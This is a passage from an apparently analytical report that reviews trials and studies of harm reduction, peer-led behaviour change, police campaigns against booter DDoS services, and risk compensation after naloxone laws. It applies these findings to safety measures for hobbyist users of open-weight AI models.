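*Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* (2025) reports on six rounds of surveys of 4,897 people who inject drugs in Kenya, conducted between 2012 and 2015 as services started from nothing. People who used needle programmes had much lower odds of having shared a syringe at their last injection (odds ratio 0.31, 0.24 to 0.40). The odds were lower still for people on substitution treatment (0.046, 0.034 to 0.061), who also injected about a fifth as often as others. The main weaknesses are that people described their own behaviour and that those who entered treatment may already have wanted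 to change.

Deaths are harder to misreport. A 2017 meta-analysis by Sordo and colleagues found 11.3 deaths per 1,000 person-years among people in methadone treatment and 36.1 among people who had left it, a ratio of 3.2 (2.65 to 3.86). The difference is large, though some of it must reflect the reasons people leave, since a relapse or a prison sentence is dangerous in itself.

Puzhko, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Prevention of Common Infections Among Opioid Users*, graded the evidence from 12 systematic reviews. They found sufficient evidence that substitution treatment prevents HIV, but only tentative evidence that it prevents hepatitis C or that needle programmes prevent HIV. They also found sufficient evidence that needle programmes and substitution treatment together prevent hepatitis C. Platt and colleagues' estimates are consistent with these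 ratings. Substitution treatment alone halved the risk of hepatitis C (0.50, 0.40 to 0.63), and combining it with a well-used needle programme cut the risk by roughly three-quarters, although only a few studies measured the combination.

### Coverage

A service can protect each of its clients and still do little for a population if it reaches too few people. Suppose a harm doesn't spread from person to person, and a service halves the risk of death for its clients. If it reaches a quarter of the people at risk, deaths fall by about an eighth, provided that its clients are typical of that group.

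Infections are different, because every case prevented can prevent others. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect R others, and that a programme reaches a fraction c of injectors and cuts the infections each of them passes on by a fraction r. An infected person then infects R(1 − cr) others on average. The epidemic shrinks if that number is below 1, which requires

c > (1 − 1/R) / r.

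If R is 1.5 and r is 0.6, the programme has to reach 56% of injectors. If R is 3, as it might be for a virus that spreads more easily, the required coverage is 111%, so the epidemic would keep growing even if everyone took part, though more slowly. If substitution treatment raises r to 0.8 while R stays at 3, reaching 83% is enough. I chose these numbers to illustrate how the same needle programme could control one virus but not another.

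*High coverage needle/syringe programs for people who inject drugs* (Des Jarlais, Feelemyer and colleagues, 2013) covers only programmes that reached at least half of local injectors, in nine low-income, middle-income and transitional countries. Newly reported HIV cases among injectors fell by 93% in Taiwan, 82% in Iran and 30% in Vietnam as programmes grew, but rose by 38% in Lithuania. In Dhaka, where the programme covered about nine in ten injectors, the share with hepatitis C fell from 66.5% to 56.4% while the share with HIV rose from 1.4% to 7%, the reverse of the usual pattern. Most of these are before-and-after comparisons, so they cannot separate the programme's effect from other changes in the epidemic.

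The Kenyan surveys show that coverage can grow unevenly. Between 2012 and 2015, needle programmes went from reaching nobody to reaching 80–86% of the people surveyed, while substitution treatment, which has a stronger effect per person, reached only 10–20%.

### Take-home naloxone

Naloxone pushes opioids off the receptors they act on and restores breathing. Take-home programmes give it to drug users, relatives and others who may be present at an overdose, and teach them how to use it.

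The most quoted results are survival figures. *Articles You Might Have Missed*, a digest of recent research, reports that in studies from 2003 to 2018, 97.3% of people given naloxone in community settings survived. Survival was 98.3% when another drug user gave the naloxone, 95.0% when a family or community member did, and 92.4% when police did. None of these figures has a comparison group, and many people survive an overdose without naloxone. Survival may be lower with police only because they arrive later.

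Comparisons between places come closer to measuring an effect. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, the 2025 review behind those survival figures, also covers a study of Massachusetts communities over time. Compared with communities where nobody enrolled in naloxone programmes, opioid overdose death rates were 27% lower where enrolment was low (confidence interval 9% to 43%) and 46% lower where it was high (24% to 61%). The larger difference at higher enrolment is encouraging, but communities that enrol many people may differ in other ways, and the data predate the spread of fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin.

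Someone else also has to give the naloxone, because a person who has stopped breathing cannot. *Agent-Based Model of Combined Community- and Jail-Based Take-Home Naloxone Distribution* is a simulation in which the highest level of community distribution prevented a median of 11.7% of overdose deaths, while giving out kits only in jails prevented at most 1.8%. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including how often a bystander is present. Economists disagree about whether laws that widen access to naloxone encourage riskier drug use.

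### Supervised consumption sites

At a supervised consumption site, trained staff watch for overdoses while people take drugs they have already obtained. Such sites have existed in Europe for nearly 40 years (Keemink, Stevens and colleagues, 2025, *Four decades of overdose prevention centres*).

Deaths inside supervised consumption sites are extremely rare. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) reports that Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 without a reported death on the premises. New York City's two sites had 48,533 visits in their first year. The Center for Health Care Strategies reports that staff intervened 636 times to prevent injury or death, and that nobody died of an overdose.

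It is much less clear whether supervised consumption sites lower deaths in the surrounding population. Garipy and colleagues found six studies since 2016, all from Canada. The two with control groups had the lowest risk of bias. In British Columbia, the monthly trend in opioid deaths per 100,000 people changed by −0.08 (−0.23 to 0.09) in areas that opened sites, relative to similar areas that did not. This interval includes both no effect and a worthwhile benefit. In Ontario, the hours that supervised booths were open were not associated with deaths across the province, although deaths were lower in London and Thunder Bay.

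The studies without control groups gave more favourable but less consistent results. Deaths fell by 5.9 a month (2.9 to 8.9) after sites opened in Edmonton, but essentially did not change in Lethbridge and Red Deer. In Toronto, deaths fell by 67% within 500 metres of a site and by a statistically insignificant 24% further away. In a correction, Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2026) noted that the Toronto study also adjusted some of its spatial analyses for neighbourhood characteristics and health services, and still found fewer deaths closer to the sites.

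Low coverage is probably part of the explanation. Garipy and colleagues cite an estimate that sites in Ontario cover less than 1% of the occasions on which people risk an overdose. Unless their clients faced much higher risks than other people, the sites could prevent every death on those occasions and still reduce overdose deaths in the province by only about 1%, which no study of provincial death rates could detect. A Toronto isolation site for homeless people during the pandemic is a small-scale example. According to *Innovations at the intersection of homelessness and substance use*, nobody died while using drugs under supervision there, but four people died of overdoses in the same building while unsupervised.

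Alberta's supervised consumption sites in Calgary and Lethbridge closed on 30 June 2026 as the province moved the money to treatment centres, leaving three sites (Patterson, 2026, *Calgary, Lethbridge supervised consumption sites close, province shifts to treatment*). In Red Deer, where the site had closed earlier, opioid deaths rose by 58.3%, according to Policy Options' *Red Deer opioid deaths rose after supervised consumption site closed* (2026). The closure is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because deaths barely changed when the site opened. The number of deaths in a small city also varies widely from year to year.

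Province-wide correlations are weaker evidence still. *Using health service data to understand unregulated toxic drug deaths in Alberta* (2026) reports that quarters with more visits to supervised sites had fewer drug deaths (a correlation of −0.59). But visits and deaths both changed over those six years for many reasons, including the pandemic, so the correlation is little evidence that the visits prevented deaths.

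Opponents of the sites often expect more crime nearby. Brown University (2023) describes a study that compared New York's two sites with syringe programmes elsewhere in the city and found no significant increase in recorded crime or emergency calls nearby. *Overdose Prevention Centers and Neighborhood Commercial Activity in New York City* (Allen, Basaraba and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in foot traffic or consumer spending. Because they cover only two sites, these studies could miss a small effect, but they are among the few in drug policy that directly measure harm to people who don't use the service.

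### Sites outside the law

New York's sites had the city's approval, but an organisation opened a site illegally in 2014 in an American city that researchers have not named. That site is the closest precedent for a community beyond official reach. Kral and colleagues reported in 2020 that people injected there 10,514 times in five years. Trained staff reversed all 33 opioid overdoses with naloxone, and nobody died.

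This is good evidence that people without official permission can run such a service competently. The people who ran this one also kept records good enough for outsiders to evaluate. But the evidence comes from one small, invitation-only site with no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 33 would have died elsewhere or whether a less careful group would have done as well.

Illegal services can also become legal. Volunteers in Vancouver put up tents for supervised drug use in September 2016, and the province authorised overdose prevention sites that December.

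### Drug checking

Some drug checking services run laboratory tests that identify each ingredient and its concentration, while a paper test strip shows only whether one substance is present. Drug checking began in Europe in the 1990s, mostly at nightclubs and other events, according to *Feasibility Study of Using Mobile Phone-Based Experience Sampling to Assess Drug Checking*. Someone who learns that their pills contain fentanyl can take less or avoid taking them alone.

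The evidence that test strips lead people to take precautions is thinner than the evidence for the other services. *Fentanyl Test Strip Use and Overdose Risk Reduction Behaviors* (2025) followed 732 people who use drugs. Those who had used test strips at the start reported taking more precautions, and taking them more often, than those who had not. Selection may bias this result too, though probably in the opposite direction from needle exchange. Careful people are more likely to test their drugs, so some of the difference may come from caution they already had. The study also measured self-reported precautions, which may not have prevented overdoses.

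Fentanyl test strips are useful but imperfect. *Testing the test strips* (Halifax, Lim and colleagues, 2024) found in laboratory tests that five batches of one brand all reacted to fentanyl and 11 related drugs. Other substances, including lidocaine and MDMA, could also cause false positives, which matter because people stop trusting a test that is often wrong. In interviews for *How do we understand the value of drug checking* (2024), some clients had doubts about the strips, and clients and staff disagreed about whether preventing overdoses was the right way to judge the service.

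### The HEALing Communities Study

The HEALing Communities Study, the largest randomised test of a whole package of measures, assigned 34 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio to an intervention and 33 to wait for it. In the intervention group, coalitions of local people and organisations used local data to choose from a list of evidence-based measures: naloxone distribution, medication for opioid addiction, and safer prescribing. Publicity campaigns encouraged people to use the services.

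Between July 2021 and June 2022, the intervention communities had 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 adults and the control communities had 51.7. The adjusted ratio was 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09). That interval runs from a 24% reduction in deaths to a 9% increase, so the trial did not establish whether the package reduced deaths.

Freisthler, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths*, found a similar result for overdose deaths from all drugs (0.92, 0.78 to 1.07). Deaths involving both an opioid and a stimulant other than cocaine were 37% lower (0.63, 0.44 to 0.91). The researchers had planned to examine that outcome, but it was one of several, and the ratios for opioids with cocaine or with benzodiazepines were close to 1, so the 37% reduction is better treated as something to test in another trial.

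Freisthler and colleagues also estimate that the intervention prevented 525 overdose deaths. They applied the control communities' unadjusted death rate to the intervention population to get this number. The unadjusted gap between the groups was 17%, but the adjusted gap was 8%, which could be due to chance. By my calculation, the adjusted gap would correspond to about 225 deaths.

They offer several explanations for the weak result. Covid overwhelmed health departments, and fentanyl spread into stimulants and counterfeit pills, where people did not expect it. Only 38% of the measures that communities eventually carried out had started by the start of the year in which the trial counted deaths. New federal and state money may also have paid for similar services in the control communities. All are plausible, and I think the late start is the most convincing because the trial recorded it directly.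 But programmes that depend on local coalitions are normally slow to start, so a faster trial might overstate what most places would achieve.

Coverage may have mattered too, although the trial could not test this. *Reach of Community-Selected Strategies to Reduce Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths* (Hall, Glasgow and colleagues, 2025) tracked the control communities once they received the intervention. Services there reached an average of 16,482 people a month, though some people may have been counted more than once. Black residents made up 20% of those who got naloxone services, compared with 15% of the population. They made up only 6% of those reached by the medication programmes, compared with 13% of Medicaid patients with opioid addiction. Across the United States, only about a quarter of adults with opioid addiction received medication in 2022. The researchers built their tracking system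 too late to use it in the first group of communities, so they could not compare reach between the two groups.

### From drug services to software users

These studies do show that people who are breaking the law will use a service if it helps them and requires little effort. Hobbyists may be less willing to adopt software safeguards, because a guard model slows the replies they get and sometimes blocks a harmless request, whereas a sterile needle is better than a used one for the person injecting.

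Selection bias would probably make a software programme look more effective than it is. Suppose a guard model has no effect, and the yearly chance of causing a harmful incident is 1% for careful users and 5% for careless ones. If 80% of the people who install it are careful, compared with 40% of everyone else, the yearly rate is 1.8% among installers and 3.4% among the others. Simply comparing these rates would make the guard model appear to cut incidents by almost half.

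Random assignment should be easier for software than for needle programmes. A model host could show different warnings to different visitors, or offer a free guard model to some of them first, without denying anyone an essential service. Measuring the result would be much harder. Drug researchers can use blood tests and death certificates, which exist whether or not anyone cooperates with a programme. A host can count clicks and downloads but cannot see what people do with the model afterwards. Like the test strip study, such a trial could show a change in precautions without showing whether harm fell.

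The number of incidents is another obstacle. The communities in the HEALing trial had more than 5,000 overdose deaths in the year that researchers compared, and the researchers still could not distinguish an 8% reduction from none. Serious incidents that investigators can trace to a particular open-weight model must be far rarer.

Almost all of these services benefit the person who uses them, even when they also protect others. For example, a client who already has HIV protects others by passing on fewer used syringes, but still gets a clean one. The trials and reviews therefore do not show whether people would accept an inconvenience that mainly protects strangers.

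## Trials of changing risky behaviour through peers and targeted messages

People sometimes put up with an inconvenience because their friends expect it of them. If outsiders could strengthen such norms, users of open-weight models might take precautions that do little to protect them. Researchers have tested this idea mostly in HIV prevention, but some studies are about behaviour that mainly harms other people.

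### Popular opinion leaders

The best-known method began in gay bars in the American South around 1990, when the psychologist Jeffrey Kelly and his colleagues tried to make safer sex normal among the regulars. Organisers start with a clearly bounded group whose size they can estimate. They observe it and ask around to learn which members the others like and trust. Over the life of the programme, they train about 15% of the group as leaders, according to *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention*, which considers the same approach for youth sports.

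The leaders then talk to their friends. The CDC's *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)* describes a leader correcting misconceptions, explaining his own precautions, such as keeping condoms nearby, and recommending them to his friend. He wears a button with the same logo as posters in the bar, which prompts questions. Each leader agrees to have at least 14 such conversations and to recruit another leader. If 15% of a group have 14 conversations each, that comes to about two for every member. The research institute RTI explains that, in theory, friends copy the behaviour and it gradually spreads until it is normal.

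In early tests in three small southern cities, unprotected anal sex fell by 15% to 29% from its starting level. Kelly and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised, controlled, community-level HIV-prevention intervention for sexual-risk behaviour among homosexual men*, then tested the method in eight small cities, four with opinion leaders and four without. Unprotected anal sex fell by 37% in the cities with leaders, and the control cities saw no similar change. But four cities per group is a small sample, and the men reported their own behaviour. British researchers who tried peer education in London gyms and Glasgow gay bars found no effect on risky sex.

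The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) sponsored a much larger trial between 2002 and 2007. *Results of the NIMH collaborative HIV/sexually transmitted disease prevention trial* (NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group, 2010) reports that researchers recruited people through 20 to 40 venues in each of five countries. They matched the venues in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to have opinion leaders. aidsmap's *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention* reports that 18,147 people took part, in places that included Chinese markets, Indian wine shops and Russian student dormitories. Over two years, the share who reported unprotected sex fell by about 33% both in venues with leaders and in venues without them. New sexually transmitted infections fell by about 20% in both groups.

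### Why both groups improved

The researchers suggest that the comparison group got such good services that the leaders had little to add. Everyone in the trial had access to condoms, repeated testing, treatment for infections and extensive counselling, which was far more than most of them would normally have received. Many of these services stopped when the funding ran out.

This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the leaders and the services influenced largely the same people. If the services had cut unprotected sex by 33% and the leaders had independently cut what remained by 30%, it would have fallen to 0.67 × 0.70, or 47% of its starting level, a drop of 53%. A trial of 18,000 people would very likely have detected the difference between 53% and 33%. As aidsmap points out, the trial cannot show what leaders would achieve without the other services, because no group had leaders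 alone.

A smaller trial in Bulgaria suggests that advice from peers can add to the effect of counselling. It enrolled 286 Roma men from 52 social networks, all of whom received testing, treatment and counselling at the start. The men whose network leaders had also learned to advise them reported a larger fall in unprotected sex than the others.

The NIMH interviews may have had an effect of their own. Each one lasted 45 minutes and covered the person's sexual behaviour in detail, which could have made people more careful or just taught them which answers sounded responsible. Infections also fell, which suggests that people changed their behaviour and not only their answers, although treating existing infections would also have prevented some new ones. In China and Russia, people in the groups with leaders had less genital herpes, but with several infections compared across five countries,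 a couple of such differences could easily arise by chance.

The case for using opinion leaders among open-weight users is a little stronger than the NIMH result implies, because hobbyists get nothing like the intensive counselling in that trial. But the trial also shows why pilot projects need a comparison group. Without one, the researchers would have credited the leaders with cutting unprotected sex by a third.

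### Peer educators among people who inject drugs

Drug researchers have worked with smaller groups, usually one person and the people they inject with. HPTN 037, run by the HIV Prevention Trials Network, recruited injectors in Philadelphia and in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and asked each to bring in at least two others from their network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Psychosocial Interventions* reports that the trial included 414 networks with 1,123 HIV-negative people. Everyone received HIV testing and counselling. In 204 of the networks, peer educators also attended six group sessions and two refreshers on how to promote safer injecting and safer sex. The researchers followed participants for up to 30 months.

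*Constructing Taxonomies*, a later analysis of the Philadelphia data, reports that risky injecting fell sharply but the training made no difference to sexual risk. As in the NIMH trial, much of the improvement occurred in the comparison group too, though peer education seems to have had some additional effect in Philadelphia. Too few people caught HIV for the trial to show whether the training prevented infections.

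SHIELD (Self-Help in Eliminating Life-Threatening Diseases) was an earlier trial in Baltimore with 250 people, about half of whom injected drugs. One group attended ten small-group sessions that trained them to do outreach among their peers, while the controls attended ten sessions without that training. Six months later, the trained participants were about three times as likely as the controls to report less risky injecting. Attention alone can't explain the difference, because both groups received equal time. But the training also taught participants which answers would be seen as good, which may have influenced what they reported.

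Blood tests are harder to influence than participants' own reports, and they have given conflicting results. *Effects of a social network intervention on HIV seroconversion* describes the design of a trial in three Ukrainian cities that trained injectors with a programme based on SHIELD. Booth and colleagues reported in 2016 that substantially fewer people caught HIV in the trained networks than in the control networks. In five American cities, researchers randomly assigned 854 injectors aged 15 to 30 to six sessions of either peer-education training or watching and discussing videos (*Peer-Education Intervention to Reduce Injection Risk Behaviors*). Reported injection risk fell 29% more in the trained group, but the two groups caught hepatitis C at about the same rate.

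*Peer education for HIV prevention among high-risk groups* pooled 60 articles and found 36% less HIV infection with peer education, along with less sharing of equipment. Some articles were cohort studies or repeated surveys, so selection and general trends could explain part of the difference.

Peer education may work partly by changing the educators' own behaviour. HPTN 037 drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which predicts that someone who has just told a friend not to share needles will feel uncomfortable sharing them. A hobbyist who helped write a guide to safer fine-tuning might likewise become more careful, even if few others read it.

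### Interrupting violence

Violence interruption programmes try to protect the person who might get shot, whereas people who stop sharing needles protect themselves. The programmes employ "credible messengers", people who grew up in the same area or have been involved in violence themselves, because clients who distrust officials may listen to them. These workers mediate disputes before anyone retaliates and, over time, try to change the norm that insults must be answered with violence (*Curbing the Epidemic of Community Firearm Violence after the Bruen Decision*).

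Cure Violence, which began in Chicago, is the most widely copied programme. *Adapting Cure Violence for Southwest Philadelphia* cites a review of 20 evaluations. Five concluded that the programme worked, ten had mixed results, and five found no effect or an increase in violence.

Some of this variation is probably random. A neighbourhood that averages ten shootings a year will often have seven or thirteen by chance, so a real drop of 30% is hard to detect in a single year. Cities also tend to start programmes after an unusually bad period, when shootings would probably have fallen anyway. *Charting the Characteristics of Public Health Approaches to Preventing Violence* adds that programme areas often border similar neighbourhoods, which makes comparisons less clear, and that sites struggle to keep to the original method when political priorities change. Programmes therefore differ, and an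 average across them may not describe any of them well.

Evaluators also have to decide which harms to count. Advance Peace, which offers long-term mentoring to people involved in shootings, began in Richmond, California. Firearm homicides there fell by 55% over several years, but violence without firearms increased. The programme may have caused both changes, one or neither, but a study that counted only gun deaths would have missed the increase.

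These programmes are the best evidence that insiders can sometimes persuade people not to hurt others. But the insiders can also appeal to self-interest, because a man who doesn't retaliate is less likely to be shot or imprisoned.

### Arrests, takedowns and advertisements in the booter market

Attackers in the market for denial-of-service attacks have less reason to worry about themselves. These attacks flood a computer or website with traffic until it stops responding, and websites called booters sell them for about $10 to $20 a month. The customers are often young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline, and they need no technical skill. This market is probably the closest case researchers have measured to the malicious use of open-weight models by hobbyists.

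Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared the effects of several police interventions on this market. They counted attacks with honeypots, decoy servers that booters mistake for machines they can use to amplify traffic, so the results did not depend on users' honesty. They then fitted a model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + b (during an intervention).

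The percentage change is eᵇ − 1. For an FBI operation in December 2018, b was −0.393, so attacks were 32% below the expected level (e⁻⁰·³⁹³ ≈ 0.68).

| Event | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% fewer worldwide | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case (December 2017) | 24% fewer worldwide | 3 weeks |
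| Police advertisements in the UK (December 2017 to June 2018) | Growth stopped in the UK | 7 or 8 months |
| Takedown of the Webstresser booter, with arrests (April 2018) | 21% fewer worldwide | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | 40% fewer worldwide | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three people (December 2018) | 32% fewer worldwide | 10 weeks |

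Punishing individuals had no consistent effect. The two sentencings in the table coincided with falls in attacks, but other well-publicised cases did not. In a follow-up paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) counted 45 arrests, 38 of them in campaigns that had no detectable effect on attacks. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

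The HackForums closure had the longest-lasting worldwide effect. It removed the place where booters advertised and users compared them, and no single forum replaced it. The forum's owner carried out the closure after a phone call from an FBI agent.

The advertisements were the mildest measure. When people in the UK searched Google for booter-related terms, the National Crime Agency showed them a notice that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on UK targets had been rising through 2017, with a slope of 3.2 on the study's trend line. During the campaign the UK slope fell to −0.1, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

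Collier and colleagues interviewed booter operators and read their customers' chats to find out why advertisements might work. Most customers bought a few attacks and then lost interest, so the market depended on newcomers. Many believed that booting was legal or that nobody would care, and even other customers often mocked it as childish. An advertisement could reach newcomers while they were looking for a booter, before they became attached to the group. Established customers didn't need to search and probably never saw it.

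The advertisements may not have caused all of this. The study covered only one country with advertisements, and British officers were also visiting young people's homes to warn them. For the worldwide effects, the researchers looked for unexplained drops in attacks and then matched them to events, which makes coincidences more likely. They acknowledge this and are cautious about cause and effect.

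### Later campaigns

Other police forces copied the advertisements with less success. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using honeypot data from the same Cambridge research centre. They compared the change in attacks in each country with the change over the same weeks in similar countries with no campaign. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns and fell by 36% during the Portuguese one.

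Advertisements may still work, because the estimates were so imprecise that even a 27% fall in Denmark was not statistically significant. But the British result now looks much less reliable, or may have depended on the home visits.

The Dutch police also tested different wordings. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that messages about social disapproval, such as a reminder that attacks spoil the game for friends, attracted more clicks than warnings about the law. But when Moneva and Leukfeldt studied the campaign that included this test, they found no effect on attacks.

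Police then combined takedowns with persuasion. In December 2022 they seized the domains of 48 booters, and the National Crime Agency ran fake booter sites that warned anyone who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. Part of the fall may have been the usual lull around Christmas. Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. The rest returned after a median of one day, but with 80% to 90% less traffic. A smaller round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on attacks.

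Vu and colleagues also read posts on HackForums and found that far fewer people now described booting as legal or safe from the police. The number of attacks recovered even though the forum's norm had apparently shifted. Customers may have moved to new booters, or the people who changed their minds may not have been launching most of the attacks.

### Which methods suit anonymous groups

The opinion leader method would be hard to use in an online forum. In a bar, organisers can see who is there and whom the others listen to. Online, nobody knows how many people read a forum without posting, and one person can run several accounts. Download counts show whose models are popular, and if a few redistributors supply most users, they might serve as opinion leaders. But some will be popular because they remove refusals, and would lose standing by recommending more caution. They might be more willing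 to support a narrower norm, such as never making sexual images of real people.

The amount of contact required is another difficulty. Fifteen percent of a bar's 200 regulars is 30 people, but 15% of a forum's 100,000 members is 15,000. In a more intensive trial that aidsmap describes, 101 of 314 men trained as leaders in nine three-hour sessions. A single post can reach thousands of people, but these trials tested repeated conversations between people who knew each other, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a post.

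Members also have to stay long enough for a norm to take hold. If a fifth of a forum's members leave each month, only about a quarter of those who saw a message will still be there after six months. People who expect to leave soon, or who can come back under another name, have little reason to fear disapproval. Collier and colleagues argue that weak ties among booter customers helped the police advertisements work, because the customers had no strong culture to defend. Weak ties may therefore make a group easier for outsiders to influence but less able to enforce its own rules.

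For groups like this, a message at the point of entry seems more promising than a network of trained leaders. A model host could show one on a download page or in its search results, much as the police did on Google. The wording would be harder to get right, because the police could truthfully tell every customer that booting was illegal, but running an uncensored model is usually legal. A legal warning would be accurate for someone searching for a tool to undress photographs of real people, but someone who wants a model to help write crime fiction would have good reason to ignore it.

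## Natural experiments on whether safety measures encourage risk

A notice that explains how to run an uncensored model more safely might lead readers to think that running one is fine. Opponents of needle exchanges and naloxone have raised the same worry for decades. Economists have tested it with natural experiments, in which a law or programme takes effect in some places before others, ideally for reasons unrelated to the harm they measure.

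### More risk, cancelled benefits and new recruits

Risk compensation is a change in behaviour that offsets part or all of the benefit of a safety measure. For example, a drug user might inject more often after getting naloxone, or a driver might go faster after putting on a seat belt. The best way to detect this is to follow people who get the measure over time and compare them with similar people who don't.

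By the break-even rule, a safety measure can have a large net benefit even if it leads people to take some extra risk. Testing the stronger claim that the extra risk cancels the benefit completely requires counts of harm across a population, such as overdose deaths.

A safety measure could also lead new people to take up an activity by making it look acceptable. A study of existing users would miss them, so researchers have to survey people who might start. Between 2007 and 2019, the share of American adolescents who had ever used heroin or injected a drug did not change detectably when states adopted naloxone laws. Where pharmacies dispensed more naloxone, slightly fewer adolescents had tried heroin and slightly more had injected a drug. Both differences were small enough that other influences could explain them.

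Death counts alone cannot distinguish between these claims. If deaths stay level after a naloxone law, the drug may have saved some people while riskier use killed as many others, or the drug may have reached too few people to change the total.

### Comparing places that act at different times

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose opioid deaths rise from 100 to 120 in a state that passes a naloxone law and from 100 to 130 in a state that does not. The rises are 20 and 30, so the estimated effect of the law is 10 fewer deaths. The estimate is correct only if deaths would have risen equally in both states without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two states followed similar trends before the law passed.

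When states adopt a law at different times, a state that has not yet adopted it can serve as the comparison for one that has. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) discusses whether the best comparison is a place that adopts the policy soon afterwards, much later or never. A state that is about to adopt the law may be more similar to the one that already has, but it stops being a valid comparison once its own law takes effect.

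The standard regression can also use states that already have the law as comparisons, which biases the estimate if the law's effect grows over time. In this invented example, deaths would have stayed at 100 a year without the law, which prevents 10 in its first year and 30 in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (law starts in year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late state (law starts in year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

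Between years 2 and 3, deaths fall by 10 in the late state and by 20 in the early state. If the early state is the comparison, the late state's law appears to have caused 10 extra deaths, even though the law saved lives in both states. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) avoids this error by first estimating the ordinary differences between places and years from observations without the policy. Other methods build a separate dataset for each group of adopters and compare that group only with places that have not adopted the policy.

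### The naloxone dispute

Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, estimated the effects of state laws that made naloxone easier to get, using the laws' staggered timing. They found more opioid-related emergency room visits and theft after the laws took effect, with no measurable net fall in opioid deaths.

*The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, their 2018 draft, put the increases at 15% for emergency visits and 30% for theft, and reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. Deaths rose in the South and fell in the West and Northeast, but these changes were not statistically significant. Deaths increased more in places with fewer drug treatment facilities, which suggests that people revived with naloxone benefit more when treatment is available.

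The draft describes two ways naloxone could increase drug use. People might take more risk because an overdose is less likely to kill them, or people who would have died might survive and continue using drugs. Only the first is moral hazard, and Doleac and Mukherjee could not separate the two. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects in *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* that the laws are intended to save active drug users, so it makes little sense to call their survival an unintended consequence.

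Emergency visits can also rise because a programme is working, since people who give naloxone often call an ambulance afterwards. Critics made this point in 2018, according to the journalist Jan Greene, and added that emergency visits had risen as Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, expanded. Doleac and Mukherjee had already reported that controlling for Medicaid expansion did not change their main results. After the criticism, they reanalysed parts of their work and stood by their conclusions.

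Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, finding that naloxone laws were followed by 9–10% fewer opioid deaths, although the fall appeared to come from states that adopted the laws before 2011. In a 2017 draft, they also reported that the laws did not increase recreational use of prescription painkillers.

Doleac and Mukherjee attribute the disagreement to their use of monthly city and county data, which also ran through 2015. Rees and colleagues used annual state data ending in 2014, before many states had passed their laws. More detailed data can show more precisely when an effect began, but they add few independent tests of a state law. If 39 states pass laws, a researcher has 39 policy changes to study, however many counties the dataset contains.

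Gelman found few convincing patterns in the draft's graphs and worried that existing trends could explain the results. He also doubted that an indirect effect of naloxone could outweigh its direct effect of reviving people. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the estimates. The think tank R Street's *Reviewed Work* adds that the draft followed places for at most 12 months after a law and did not examine how far errors in one period carried over into the next. Ignoring this carryover can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

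Another obstacle is that states often passed several opioid laws together. If every state adopted its naloxone law in the same month as its law protecting people who call for help, no amount of data could separate the two laws' effects. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) suggests this may be one reason studies of naloxone laws have produced mixed results on deaths.

The most direct challenge came from Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*. He argues that nobody can verify the origin of Doleac and Mukherjee's Google search data, that they dated some laws incorrectly, and that their statistical tests are invalid. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that 15 states lacked hospital data for some quarters and that figures for 10 states did not match those in the original study. Alexeev also found almost no opioid-related thefts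 on record for 2015. Filter is a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, but other researchers can check these specific claims.

Alexeev corrected the problems he could and used a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to remove trends that the usual two leave in. He found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids and told Filter that the result was "a very precise zero". Doleac and Mukherjee do not appear to have replied publicly to his paper.

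Alexeev's result removes much of the support for the claim that the laws encouraged risky drug use, but it does not show that they saved lives. If the laws had led to many more rescues, some of the people revived would probably have gone to hospital. If the laws truly had no effect on hospital visits, that could therefore mean they had little effect overall.

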